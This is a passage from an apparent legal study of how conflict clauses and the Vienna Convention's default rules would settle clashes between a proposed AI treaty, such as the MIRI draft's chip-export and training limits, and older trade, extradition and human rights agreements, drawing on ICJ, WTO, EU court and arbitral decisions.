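|---|---|
| Charter rights and obligations unaffected | The clause gives no answer, because WTO duties are not Charter duties |
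| Compatible agreements unaffected | Yes, as between the parties, because the WTO duty to allow the sale is incompatible |
| No change to existing rights, but no subordination | Unclear |
| No undermining of existing bodies | Probably, though South Korea could argue that the Council should have chosen a measure less harmful to trade |
| Obligations under named treaties unaffected | No if the list includes the WTO agreements, and otherwise the clause gives no answer |

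Drafters also need to decide whether a clause covers future agreements. If an AI treaty deferred to future treaties as well as existing ones, two parties could escape its chip controls by signing a new trade deal. Limiting the clause to "existing" agreements prevents this, but the word is ambiguous when states join in different years. It could mean agreements in force when negotiators adopted the treaty or those in force when a particular state ratified it. Specifying a date in the clause would remove this ambiguity.

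### Sovereignty clauses

Some provisions use similar language but do not rank treaties. Article 5 of the UN cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, requires parties to carry out their obligations in a manner "consistent with the principles of sovereign equality and territorial integrity" and without intervening in other states' domestic affairs. Under the same article, the convention does not entitle a state to perform functions in another state's territory that the other's law reserves for its own authorities. Police investigating a fraud therefore cannot rely on the convention to search an office abroad. If the convention conflicted with an extradition treaty, Article 5 would not determine which prevailed.

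Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It gives the organisation's staff, the WHO Secretariat, no authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national laws or policies, or to require measures such as lockdowns and vaccine mandates. A separate article covers the agreement's relationship to other treaties.

Governments would probably ask for similar reassurance in an AI treaty. Adding the WHO wording to the MIRI draft would nullify much of it, because the draft's technical body could, for example, order a developer to pause a training run or require a country to gather its chips into fewer buildings. The cybercrime wording could also lead to disputes over challenge inspections. After the Executive Council called one, the host state would have 24 hours to grant access, and during that time foreign officials could inspect people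 and vehicles leaving the site. Local police normally carry out searches of this kind. A host that wanted to delay could cite the sovereignty clause, and other parties would reply that it had consented to the specific inspection rules. Adding "except as this Agreement provides" would avoid the argument but make the reassurance much weaker.

### What the AI texts contain

MIRI's draft contains no general conflict clause, though a few passages come close. The preamble recalls "the precedent of prior arms control and nonproliferation agreements" but does not preserve anything in them. Article X requires parties to use satellites and other intelligence tools "consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". That wording follows Cold War arms-control treaties and applies only to monitoring compliance. Article XII cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter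 as support for Protective Actions, but the draft does not make those actions subject to the Charter. Article XV says "Nothing in this Article limits the applicability of Article XII", which resembles a without-prejudice clause but concerns only two parts of the same draft. It means that a state that withdraws remains exposed to Protective Actions.

In their commentary, Scher and colleagues do consider one gap between the draft and an existing treaty. The draft would require parties to offer asylum or humanitarian protection to people who report violations. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution on certain grounds. Scher and colleagues suggest that states may need to amend or supplement the Convention so that AI whistleblowers clearly qualify.

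Extradition could cause a more direct conflict. Suppose an engineer reveals a secret data centre and flees abroad, and the engineer's home state charges them with espionage and requests extradition under a treaty with the host country. Many extradition treaties exempt political offences, which might solve the problem. If no exemption applied, the host would have promised to protect the engineer under the AI treaty and to surrender them under the extradition treaty. If the home state were also a party to the AI treaty, its prosecution could breach the draft's ban on retaliation, which covers criminal proceedings. But the draft does not provide that its protection overrides the extradition treaty.

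Scher and colleagues expect governments would divide the draft's contents among several agreements, as they did with nuclear weapons. Conflict clauses would then be more necessary, because the agreements would have to be compatible. For example, a treaty on chip exports might presume that sales between its members are lawful, while another treaty on training limits might require a member to stop supplying a particular laboratory.

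A clause could also be added later. Under Article XIV of the MIRI draft, amendments take effect when the Executive Council adopts them by consensus. The other parties can recommend changes but not vote on them. The United States and China could therefore add a clause placing the AI treaty above the trade agreements of countries that had already joined. A government concerned about which treaty prevails would be wise to settle the question before ratifying.

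A sister version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law", and it also has no general conflict clause. However, any party could block an amendment by voting against it or, if the treaty's council had recommended it, by rejecting it within 90 days. This would give a small state more protection against a clause it disliked, but would make the treaty harder to fix.

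The compute-cap treaty that Miotti published also lacks a clause on other treaties. Article XI opens with "Nothing in this Treaty affects the right of any State or group of States", which echoes Article VII of the NPT. The NPT article protects the right of groups of states to conclude regional treaties keeping their territories free of nuclear weapons, whereas Article XI protects the right to regulate AI by other criteria, such as test performance, and to add rules for systems below the ban. Extra rules for systems in the regulated band must not interfere with the treaty's obligations. The European Union could therefore keep its own AI rules, but Article XI would not preserve an older treaty requiring a state to permit trade in AI systems. The text also doesn't state that the cap would override such a treaty, although the ban covers transfers of systems above the threshold. Three other articles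 mention the UN, in connection with reports to the Security Council, the peaceful settlement of disputes under Article 33 of the Charter, and the Secretary-General's role as depositary, but none of them ranks the treaty against other agreements.

Only the Council of Europe convention deals with other treaties at any length. Under Article 21, it cannot be read as "limiting, derogating from or otherwise affecting" human rights, or related rights and obligations, guaranteed by a party's own laws or other agreements. A government therefore could not use the convention's flexible language to justify less protection than the European Convention on Human Rights requires. Article 22 allows each party to grant wider protection. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), this includes protection under existing and future treaties.

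Article 27 is the general conflict clause. If two or more parties have already concluded a treaty on the same matters, they may continue to apply that treaty in a way that is "not inconsistent with the object and purpose" of the convention. According to the explanatory report, this includes trade agreements. The test is looser than the one in the nuclear ban treaty, because an older agreement can depart from a detail of the convention as long as it does not defeat the convention's overall aim.

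The clause does not mention later agreements, whereas the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention expressly covers them. A later ban on superintelligence would have to rely on Article 22, and its supporters could argue that preventing extinction is a wider protection of the right to life. They might never need that argument, since the convention does not oblige any state to permit the training of powerful models.

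A second paragraph of Article 27 lets EU members apply EU rules in their relations with each other. Lawyers call this a disconnection clause. For example, France and Germany would deal with each other under the EU's AI Act, but France would have to apply the convention in full with Japan if both had ratified it. The paragraph also covers countries outside the EU, such as Norway, to the extent that EU rules bind them. Other parties accepted this on condition that it does not prejudice the convention's purpose or its "full application with other Parties". States cannot add broader exceptions by reservation, because the convention permits only a limited reservation for federal states.

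### Three clauses for a catastrophic-risk treaty

The Council of Europe wording suits a convention that sets broad principles. A treaty with numerical limits and intrusive inspections would need more precise wording, and its drafters could choose among at least three approaches.

The most cautious clause would read: "This Agreement does not affect the rights and obligations of the Parties under existing international agreements." Governments could sign without checking their existing agreements for conflicts, and trade ministries would have little reason to object. But the treaty's limits would no longer be uniform. The Netherlands would have to let ASML ship its machine if WTO rules required this, whatever the Executive Council decided. A country with fewer trade agreements would have to enforce controls that its competitors were excused from. Each state would also need to know what every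 other party had promised elsewhere before it could judge how much protection the AI treaty offered. For people who believe that one successful violation could kill everyone, making the treaty easier to sign does not justify these gaps.

At the other extreme, the treaty could provide: "Between the Parties, this Agreement prevails over any other international agreement to the extent of a conflict, except the Charter of the United Nations." The Dutch government would then have to block the sale, and South Korea, having accepted the same clause, would have a weak basis for complaint. The exception for the Charter changes nothing, since Article 103 would apply anyway. This clause would slow ratification and narrow support for the treaty, because every government would have to review its agreements first, and some would find obligations they were unwilling to set aside. As written, the clause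 would also override human rights treaties, which could matter for the MIRI draft's ban on publishing certain research. Drafters would probably have to add an exception for human rights treaties.

This clause would not protect a party against states outside the AI treaty, which would keep whatever WTO rights they had. A party that cut off supplies to a buyer in one of those states might face a legal claim or lawful trade retaliation, and it would have to renegotiate the older agreement, withdraw from it or accept the consequences. Drafters could reduce such conflicts in future by copying Article 8 of the North Atlantic Treaty, in which the parties promised not to enter into engagements that conflict with the treaty.

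A compromise would give priority only to the treaty's central controls. For the MIRI draft, it might read: "Between the Parties, Articles IV to VII prevail over other agreements to the extent of a conflict. The remaining Articles do not affect existing agreements. Nothing in this Agreement affects obligations under the Charter or human rights treaties." Articles IV to VII contain the training limits and the controls on chips, so the Dutch government would again have to block the sale. This version is the most plausible starting point for negotiations, because governments would accept the legal drawbacks of priority only where it matters most to the treaty.

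Giving priority only to a protected group of articles would leave the effect of the others uncertain. Whistleblower asylum and challenge inspections are both in Article X, which is outside that group. An extradition treaty could require a host country to surrender an engineer who revealed a secret data centre, unless human rights law forbade it. An older agreement that lets an ally control access to its military base in a host country could delay an inspection there. Drafters should add inspections to the priority list, because training limits are of little use if nobody can check them, but they would then have to persuade every government that hosts foreign bases to agree.

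## How courts and tribunals read these clauses

A conflict clause prevents a dispute only if governments agree on its meaning. If they disagree, they may take the dispute to a court or arbitral tribunal (a panel set up for a particular case) whose authority they have accepted. The judges or arbitrators will normally interpret the clause under Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention. The International Court of Justice regards both articles as customary law, so the same method applies to states outside the convention, such as the United States.

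### The method of Articles 31 and 32

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters read a treaty in good faith and give its words their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. They weigh these elements together. The context includes the whole text, including its preamble and annexes, and any related agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. A word has a special meaning if the parties intended one. For example, the MIRI draft defines superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity, so a party could not rely on a looser dictionary definition.

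Interpreters must also consider later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means, and later practice that shows such agreement. Practice can support a reading that differs from the treaty's apparent meaning. Article 27 of the Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for most important Security Council decisions, which suggests that all five must vote in favour. But the Council had long adopted resolutions while a permanent member abstained, and the International Court of Justice accepted that practice in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia.

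The practice of a few parties is not enough to settle what a treaty means. When Australia challenged Japan's whaling programme in the Antarctic, it relied partly on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission. In 2014 the court held that these did not establish an agreed reading of the whaling convention, because many had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's. Similarly, the United States and China could not fix the meaning of an AI treaty for every party by consistently applying their own reading on the Executive Council. The other parties would have to accept that reading, although a tribunal might treat their silence as acceptance if they had good reason to object and did not.

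Under Article 32, interpreters can use the drafting history and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty to confirm a reading they have already reached. They can use this material to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Negotiators who reject an exemption for existing chip contracts should therefore make sure the records show the rejection, because a government may later argue that a vague clause contains that exemption.

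Sometimes the meaning of a word has changed since the states agreed the text. The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), the conclusions of the study group that examined Article 103, allows interpreters to consider later technical and legal developments, especially where a treaty uses open or evolving concepts. It cites the 2005 Iron Rhine arbitration, in which the tribunal held that an 1839 treaty giving Belgium a transport route to Germany through the Netherlands also covered the modernisation of a railway. A trade agreement from 2005 on "computer equipment" might likewise cover AI chips, and so conflict with an AI treaty that the trade negotiators could not have foreseen.

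Software might eventually do some of this interpretation. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that refuse actions that would breach a chosen treaty. These agents would need to interpret the treaty, either under the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules or under special rules, perhaps with an arbitral body to settle doubts. An agent could probably apply a numerical training limit fairly easily. A clause that preserves "compatible" agreements would be harder to apply, because lawyers disagree about how much such clauses protect.

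### Avoiding conflict and giving every clause some effect

Judges presume that states do not intend to contradict their existing obligations. The International Law Commission describes it as a generally accepted principle that when several rules bear on one issue, interpreters should as far as possible read them as a single set of compatible duties.

The International Court of Justice applied a similar presumption in a case about Portuguese enclaves inside India. In December 1955 Portugal accepted the court's jurisdiction, but reserved the right to exclude categories of dispute later by notifying the UN. Three days later it sued India. India argued that the reservation made Portugal's acceptance invalid, because Portugal could use it to pull out of a case that had already begun. In 1957 the court disagreed. It presumed that governments intend their texts to operate "in accordance with existing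 law and not in violation of it", so it read the reservation as applying only to future cases.

This presumption helps only when the wording allows more than one reading. If one treaty requires a shipment and another forbids it, no interpretation will allow a state to obey both.

Judges also try to give every provision some effect. The WTO's Appellate Body relied on this principle in its first decision, *US–Gasoline* (1996), when it held that interpreters may not reduce whole clauses of a treaty to "redundancy or inutility". A tribunal would therefore be reluctant to conclude that a conflict clause in an AI treaty had no legal effect, and equally reluctant to read the clause so broadly that the treaty's export controls never applied.

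But judges cannot use the principle to repair a treaty that does not work. The peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania after the Second World War provided for three-member commissions to settle disputes. Each side would appoint one member, and the UN Secretary-General would choose the third if the two sides could not agree. The three governments refused to appoint anybody. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that the Secretary-General could not create a two-member commission without them, even though this left the other side with no remedy under the procedure. The court said its duty was to interpret the treaties, not to revise them.

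### Historic rights in the South China Sea

The fullest recent decision on a conflict clause concerns Article 311 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China claimed historic rights to fish, oil and other resources within the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea on Chinese maps. Some of that area lies within 200 nautical miles of the Philippines, where the convention gives the coastal state sovereign rights over resources. The Philippines began arbitration in 2013. China rejected the tribunal's jurisdiction and refused to take part, but the convention allows a case to continue when one side stays away, as the American Society of International Law explained.

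In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), the five arbitrators applied Article 311 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to historic rights, although the article deals with other agreements and historic rights are not agreements. They reasoned that earlier rights continue if the convention expressly preserves them or if they are compatible with it, and that otherwise the convention prevails. Nothing in the convention expressly preserved historic rights to resources in the disputed waters, so the result depended on whether they were compatible with it.

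The arbitrators started with the text of the convention, which gives the coastal state sovereign rights over the resources of its zone and lists what other states may do there, such as sail, fly and lay cables. Foreign boats can fish only if the coastal state cannot harvest the whole allowable catch, and a history of fishing in the area is one factor among several in deciding who gets the surplus. The arbitrators concluded that such a detailed scheme excluded a separate historic claim. The context supported this reading, because the convention was written to settle "all issues relating to the law of the sea", according to its preamble, and Article 309 forbids reservations unless another article expressly permits them.

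The arbitrators found no ambiguity that required them to use the drafting history, but they examined it because the dispute was so sensitive. Japan and the Soviet Union, which had the largest distant-water fishing fleets, had tried to protect states that traditionally fished off other countries' coasts, but the other negotiators rejected their proposals. China had been among the strongest opponents of any duty to share a coastal state's resources with foreign fleets. The arbitrators held that, as between China and the Philippines, the convention superseded any historic rights China may have had to these resources beyond the limits it sets.

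The arbitrators found that Filipino and Chinese fishermen kept their traditional fishing rights within 12 nautical miles of Scarborough Shoal. The convention had created a new system for resources further out, but it left in place much of the older law on waters within that limit.

The arbitrators also explained why Britain's promises to Mauritius about the Chagos Islands had survived. Britain had promised to return the islands once it no longer needed them for defence, and to give Mauritius the benefit of any oil or minerals found there. It repeated these promises after states adopted the convention. The arbitrators treated the repetition as a new arrangement between two parties, which Article 311 permits within limits. If an AI treaty allowed similar side arrangements, a party could try to save an old chip deal by reaffirming it.

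This decision would help a government argue that an AI treaty overrides older entitlements. The MIRI draft regulates chip transfers in detail, with different rules for parties and non-parties, so a tribunal could infer that its drafters wanted no other exceptions. But the arbitrators began their reasoning with Article 311, and the draft has no equivalent. The award also formally binds only China and the Philippines, and China does not accept it.

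### How the EU court protects outside states

European judges have interpreted a much broader clause for more than sixty years. Article 351 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements that member states made with non-members before 1958 or, for states that joined later, before they joined. It provides that rights and obligations under those agreements "shall not be affected by the provisions of the Treaties". Its second paragraph requires members to take all appropriate steps to eliminate any incompatibility between those agreements and the Treaties.

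The European Court of Justice ruled in 1962 that the first paragraph does not let a member keep every advantage it had under an older agreement, though the paragraph might allow this if read alone. Italy was charging duties on radio parts from other member states above the level the new European treaty allowed, and it relied on its rights under an older trade agreement. The court held that a state which accepts a new obligation gives up any earlier rights that conflict with it, so far as this is necessary to perform the obligation. Italy therefore could not rely on the older agreement against its fellow members.

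The best-known ruling on the clause came in 1980. Ireland had prosecuted Juan Burgoa, the master of a Spanish fishing boat, for fishing without permission in its waters. Spain had not yet joined the European Community. Burgoa argued that a 1964 fisheries convention gave Spanish boats access, and that the predecessor of Article 351 preserved that access. The court held that "rights" in the article meant the rights of non-member countries, and "obligations" meant the corresponding duties of member states. Community institutions could not obstruct a member state in performing those duties, but the Community did not take on the member state's obligations to the non-member country. The ruling did not help Burgoa, because the court found that later fishing arrangements between Spain and the Community had replaced the older regime.

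Later cases have kept the protection narrow. In *Evans Medical* (1995), the court held that Article 351 does not cover measures that an older agreement permits but does not require, since a member state can obey both the agreement and EU law by not taking the measure. In *Kadi*, the court added that the article cannot justify departures from the EU's founding principles.

The duty to eliminate incompatibilities can be demanding. Portugal had an older shipping agreement with Yugoslavia that reserved cargo for the two countries' ships, contrary to Community law. Portugal pointed to the difficult political situation in Yugoslavia, but in 2000 the court held that Portugal had to end the agreement if it could not renegotiate it. In 2009 the court ruled against Austria and Sweden over investment treaties that guaranteed investors the free transfer of money. The EU had not used its emergency power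 to restrict such transfers, but the court considered the treaties incompatible because they could block a future restriction.

An AI treaty could take the same approach. Parties would honour existing chip contracts with outside states at first, but would have to renegotiate or end them as soon as they lawfully could. The Austrian and Swedish rulings would also be relevant to the MIRI draft, because its Director-General can tighten some limits immediately in an emergency. A long-term supply agreement might be incompatible with that power even before the Director-General used it. However, EU judges can enforce Article 351 against member states that have accepted their authority in advance. Without a similar institution, the duty to renegotiate under a global AI treaty would depend on each party's goodwill.

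### When two treaties cover one dispute

A newer and more specific treaty does not necessarily displace an older, general one. In 1993 Australia, Japan and New Zealand signed a convention to manage southern bluefin tuna, a valuable and overfished species. The convention's commission set catch limits by consensus. In 1998 Japan began what it called an experimental fishing programme on top of its normal catch, without the other two governments' consent. Australia and New Zealand sued under the law of the sea convention, which requires states to cooperate in conserving such fish. Japan replied that only the 1993 convention governed the dispute.

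In August 2000 an arbitral tribunal rejected that argument. The tribunal said it was "a commonplace of international law and State practice" for several treaties to bear on one dispute, and that a single act could breach more than one of them. A detailed agreement that implements a broad one does not automatically end states' duties under the broad one.

Australia and New Zealand lost anyway. The 1993 convention allowed a dispute to go to a court or to arbitration only if every side agreed, and the tribunal held, by four votes to one, that this requirement excluded the compulsory procedures of the law of the sea convention. Japan still had duties under both treaties, but the tribunal had no power to decide whether Japan had breached them. The point is still open to argument, because the arbitrators in the South China Sea case held in 2015, at an earlier stage of that case, that states must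 exclude those procedures clearly.

The same problem could arise if governments divided the MIRI draft among several agreements. A main treaty on superintelligence might provide for compulsory arbitration, while a later agreement on chip exports provided only for consultations. A party accused of secret exports could then argue that the later agreement had removed the tribunal's jurisdiction over the whole dispute. Drafters could prevent this by stating in the chip agreement that the main treaty's procedures still apply.

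### Reading one treaty in the light of another

Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take into account relevant rules of international law that apply "in the relations between the parties", even if the treaty they are interpreting has no conflict clause. Lawyers disagree about how much outside law this brings in and, when the outside rule comes from another treaty, which states must have joined that treaty.

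The International Court of Justice relied heavily on the provision in *Oil Platforms* (2003). In 1987 and 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf after a missile and a mine had hit ships there. Iran sued under a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce. The United States invoked the treaty's exception for measures "necessary to protect" a party's "essential security interests", and argued that it covered more than lawful self-defence. The court refused to read the exception "wholly independently" of international law on the use of force. It found that the attacks were not lawful self-defence, so the exception did not cover them.

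Iran's claim failed on another ground, because the treaty protected commerce between the two countries and the court found that the attacks had not interrupted any. Some platforms were under repair when they were attacked, and an American embargo had stopped the oil trade before the later attacks. Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised the majority for using a rule about interpretation to replace the treaty's own test with a different body of law. Her objection has some force, because the exception requires a measure to be necessary and does not mention self-defence. But the majority's approach makes it risky for a party to an AI treaty to treat a vague security exception as permission to do what general international law forbids.

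The membership question arose in *EC–Biotech* (2006), a WTO dispute. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained that the European Communities had stopped approving genetically modified products between 1999 and 2003. The Europeans wanted the panel to read WTO rules in light of the Convention on Biological Diversity and its Cartagena Protocol, which allow governments to take precautions when the science is uncertain. The United States had joined neither treaty, and Argentina and Canada had not ratified the protocol.

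The panel held that "the parties" in Article 31(3)(c) means all the parties to the treaty under interpretation, in this case every WTO member. It therefore had no duty to take either environmental treaty into account. It did not decide what a panel may do if all the states in the dispute have joined the outside treaty. It accepted that other treaties can help show what a word ordinarily means, much as a dictionary does. The Europeans lost the main part of the case because the panel found that they had unduly delayed approving products.

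The International Law Commission's study group worked on the same question while the panel's report was still interim and supposedly confidential. According to *ILC Report on "Fragmentation" is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006), the study group openly disagreed with the panel in its own report and did not think that all WTO members had to have adopted an outside treaty. Its formal conclusions are less definite. They describe other treaties as "of particular relevance" where parties to the treaty being interpreted have also joined them, but do not specify how many.

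The panel's approach keeps the meaning of WTO rules the same for everyone. If judges used whatever treaties the two sides happened to share, one trade rule could have dozens of meanings. The drawback is that hardly any treaty has the same members as the WTO, so a strict test would prevent judges from using nearly all other treaties to interpret trade law. The Appellate Body had been more flexible in *US–Shrimp* (1998), where it used several environmental agreements to decide that sea turtles were an "exhaustible natural resource", although some of the states in the dispute had not joined them all. That ruling concerned the meaning of a single phrase, so it is not a direct answer to the panel.

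An AI treaty would be at a disadvantage under the panel's test. Suppose forty states joined it, all of them WTO members. A tribunal interpreting the AI treaty would have to consider WTO rules, because they apply between all forty, but a WTO panel would not have to consider the AI treaty, because more than a hundred WTO members would not be parties to it. If one of the forty then challenged another's chip ban at the WTO, the panel might decline to read the trade rules in light of a treaty that both had joined. It could still use the treaty as evidence that many governments considered advanced chips dangerous.

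### Does a broad clause empty the treaty?

These decisions do not settle how to read an AI treaty's unqualified promise to leave existing agreements unaffected. Article 311 protects only compatible agreements, while Article 351 covers only agreements with outside states. The International Law Commission also found little case law on conflicts between successive treaties. Lawyers can therefore argue either that a broad clause lets every older agreement override the new treaty, or that it removes only unintended conflicts.

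The best argument for the broad reading is that governments chose the clause's wording. They could have limited it to "compatible" agreements, as the negotiators of Article 311 did, and a judge who adds that word is revising the treaty. Article 30(2) of the Vienna Convention allows states to make one treaty give way to another, and some governments may have ratified the AI treaty only because the clause protected their older commitments. The broad reading also gives the clause a clear function, since agreements compatible with the new treaty hardly need protection.

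Supporters of a narrow reading can rely on the treaty's object and purpose. Governments that spend years negotiating controls on dangerous chips are unlikely to have wanted any trade agreement to defeat those controls. The principle of effect applies to the controls as much as to the conflict clause. Read narrowly, the clause would still prevent a party from claiming that the new treaty implicitly cancelled older agreements on similar subjects, and it would still require judges to reconcile the texts where they can. The Commission's advice to drafters also supports this reading, since it recommends that conflict clauses refer to specific provisions and do not undermine the treaty's object and purpose.

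The broad reading is stronger when the clause is unqualified and the conflict is direct. A treaty's purpose can help a judge choose between two possible meanings, but "does not affect existing rights and obligations" is hard to read as letting the new treaty override them when the two conflict. The narrow reading is much more persuasive if the clause is qualified, or if the drafting history shows that negotiators meant to override a particular older agreement.

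A broad clause would also weaken some parts of an AI treaty more than others. Many trade agreements require states to allow exports, so the clause could leave large gaps in the chip controls. Few treaties require a government to let anybody train a powerful model, so a limit on training would mostly survive. A company might argue that a training ban breached an investment treaty, but tribunals that uphold such claims usually award money, which would not entitle the company to start training.

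### An example: a promise to supply chips

Suppose state A makes AI chips. In 2028 it signs a treaty with state B, promising to deliver 5,000 chips a year through 2032. At the end of 2030, A joins an AI treaty with the same export rules as the MIRI draft, but B does not. Two deliveries remain, totalling 10,000 chips. At the H100 price that Scher and colleagues give for 2025, those chips would be worth a little over $300 million.

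A tribunal would first look for a way to avoid the conflict. Under the MIRI draft, a transfer to a non-party faces only a "presumption of denial", so the technical body could still approve it. A might persuade the body to approve the transfer if B agreed to keep the chips in a building that inspectors could visit. The draft also does not stop non-parties from renting computing power over the internet from monitored chips in a party's territory, so A could offer B that service instead. But the supply agreement requires A to deliver physical chips, and B does not have to accept a substitute. If the technical body refuses approval and B insists on delivery, A cannot satisfy both treaties.

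Now suppose the AI treaty uses the most cautious clause, which leaves the parties' rights and obligations under existing international agreements unaffected. A's duty to deliver existed before A joined the treaty, so the clause preserves it. A may ship the 10,000 chips, and the other parties probably cannot treat this as a breach. They could argue that the export controls exist to keep chips away from states like B, but the clause's wording favors A. A would still have to give notice and let inspectors watch the transfer.

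The result would be less certain if the 2028 treaty also allowed, but did not require, A to sell B another 2,000 chips. The clause mentions rights as well as obligations, so A could claim that it had kept this right. A tribunal that followed the EU court's reasoning would reply that the clause protects what A owes B, not A's own commercial advantages.

The result is different if the drafters have the clause preserve only rights and obligations under existing international agreements "compatible with this Agreement". A duty to deliver chips that the technical body has refused to approve is not compatible with the export ban. A therefore cannot rely on that duty against the other parties and must stop the shipments, just as China could not rely on its earlier claims against the Philippines.

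However, B never accepted this clause, so A would still owe B the chips. If A withheld them, it would breach the supply agreement and probably owe B compensation, which could include the extra cost of buying similar chips elsewhere. A could not defend itself against B's claim by citing the AI treaty. It could try to negotiate a settlement, or end the supply agreement early if the agreement allowed this.

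Different bodies might also decide the two disputes. Under the MIRI draft, a complaint that A had breached the AI treaty would go to the Executive Council, which could require A to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. B's claim for its chips would go to the court or tribunal named in the supply agreement, if it named one. Neither body would have to accept the other's reading of the clause, so A could ship the chips on a tribunal's order and then face sanctions because the Council read the clause differently. The Commission recommends linking conflict clauses to a procedure for settling disputes, where appropriate. Here, A and the other parties could agree to submit any question about the clause to one tribunal, but B would have to consent separately before that tribunal could decide its claim.

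## What happens when the AI treaty is silent

The MIRI draft has no conflict clause. If governments adopted it as written, a tribunal would turn to the default rules in Articles 30 and 41 of the Vienna Convention, and to the maxim that a specific rule displaces a general one. These defaults work fairly well when the same states have joined both treaties, but less well when membership differs. An AI treaty would almost certainly have fewer parties than the WTO or the main human rights treaties.

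### Treaties with the same parties

Article 30(3) applies when every party to an earlier treaty has also joined the later one. The earlier treaty still applies, but only where it is compatible with the later one. Suppose state A agreed in 2028 to supply chips to state B, and joined an AI treaty at the end of 2030. If B joined too, A could lawfully withhold a delivery that the AI treaty's technical body refused to approve. The supply agreement's terms on price and payment would still govern any delivery the body approved.

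Under Article 59, the earlier treaty ends altogether if the parties meant the later one to govern the whole matter, or if the two cannot be applied at the same time. A and B's agreement would probably not end this way, because the MIRI draft presumes approval for chip sales between parties and most deliveries could go ahead.

Because Article 30(3) favours the newer treaty, it could also work against an AI treaty. If all the parties later concluded a digital trade agreement that guaranteed free trade in computer hardware and did not mention the AI treaty's chip controls, the trade agreement would prevail where the two conflicted. Lawyers usually date a treaty from its adoption, so a state could not make an old agreement "later" by ratifying it late.

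Article 30 covers only treaties "relating to the same subject matter". On a narrow reading, it would rarely apply to a trade agreement and a ban on superintelligence because their topics differ. The full fragmentation report, which Martti Koskenniemi finalised for the International Law Commission in 2006, favours a practical test of whether performing one treaty affects the performance of the other. Under that test, a chip ban and a duty to allow exports share a subject when they apply to the same shipment. This reading is more useful because the narrow one would leave many real conflicts without any rule.

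### Treaties with different parties

When some parties to the earlier treaty have not joined the later one, Article 30(4) requires lawyers to consider each pair of states separately. The Netherlands, South Korea and Brazil all belong to the WTO. Suppose only the Netherlands and South Korea join an AI treaty.

| Buyer of Dutch chip equipment | Treaties it shares with the Netherlands | What governs the sale |
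|---|---|---|
| South Korea | WTO agreements and AI treaty | The AI treaty, with any WTO rules compatible with it |
| Brazil | WTO agreements only | WTO rules |
| An AI treaty party outside the WTO | AI treaty only | The AI treaty |

If the Netherlands has a duty to Brazil under WTO rules to allow a sale, and a duty to South Korea under the AI treaty to block it, Article 30(4) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not release it from either. According to the International Law Commission's study group, a state in this position is bound to each side separately and risks responsibility for whichever treaty it breaches. No general rule determines which treaty it should perform, so the Dutch government has to choose.

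In 1914, Nicaragua granted the United States exclusive rights to build a canal across its territory, although it had promised in an 1858 treaty to consult Costa Rica before making any canal agreement. Costa Rica sued, and in 1916 the Central American Court of Justice held that Nicaragua had violated its rights. But the court declined to declare the canal treaty void, because the United States had not accepted its jurisdiction. Nicaragua rejected the ruling, and the canal treaty stayed in force for decades.

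The study group recommends that states first try to resolve the conflict by negotiation. If that fails, a government has some reason to breach the trade agreement rather than the AI treaty, because money can compensate for a lost sale of equipment. If the fears behind the AI treaty are justified, nothing could compensate for the damage from a sale that led to superintelligence. A government that doubts those fears would probably breach the AI treaty instead.

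### Agreements among some of the parties

Article 41 applies when some parties to a multilateral treaty agree to change it only among themselves. If the treaty neither provides for such changes nor prohibits them, the smaller group may make the change as long as it does not affect the other parties' rights or obligations or depart from a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The group must normally notify the other parties of its plan.

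The International Law Commission notes that states often use these agreements to go further than the original treaty. For example, ten parties to the MIRI draft could lower the training limit among themselves to 10^23 FLOP. But two parties would not be allowed to exempt each other's data centres from inspection, because every other party relies on those inspections.

An AI treaty could be a side agreement of this kind. If forty WTO members restricted chip sales to one another, they would be changing their WTO obligations among themselves. *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* points out that the Commission's report accepted that some WTO members may restrict trade between themselves if they respect the rights of the rest. But in a 2015 dispute between Peru and Guatemala over duties on farm products, the WTO's Appellate Body held that members must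 use the WTO agreements' own rules on amendments, waivers and regional trade deals instead of Article 41. Under either approach, the forty could not take away the trade rights of a WTO member outside the group, such as Brazil.

### The maxim that the special rule displaces the general one

Under the maxim *lex specialis derogat legi generali*, a specific rule prevails over a general one. The maxim does not appear in the Vienna Convention, but the International Law Commission's study group calls it a generally accepted technique. A specific rule usually fits the circumstances better and is often closer to what the states intended. Opinio Juris' *From ‘Nuclear Weapons’ to ‘Climate Change’* (2025) describes the maxim as a principle of reasoning. It often helps judges combine two rules instead of discarding one. For example, in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice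 held that the human right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life continues in wartime, but that the more specific law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary.

In a dispute over AI chips, each side could claim that its treaty prevails as the more specific one, since the MIRI draft is more specific about chips and WTO law about export restrictions. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI governance will involve many overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. In that case, a trade panel and an AI council could each rule that its own treaty prevails, and no higher body would choose between them.

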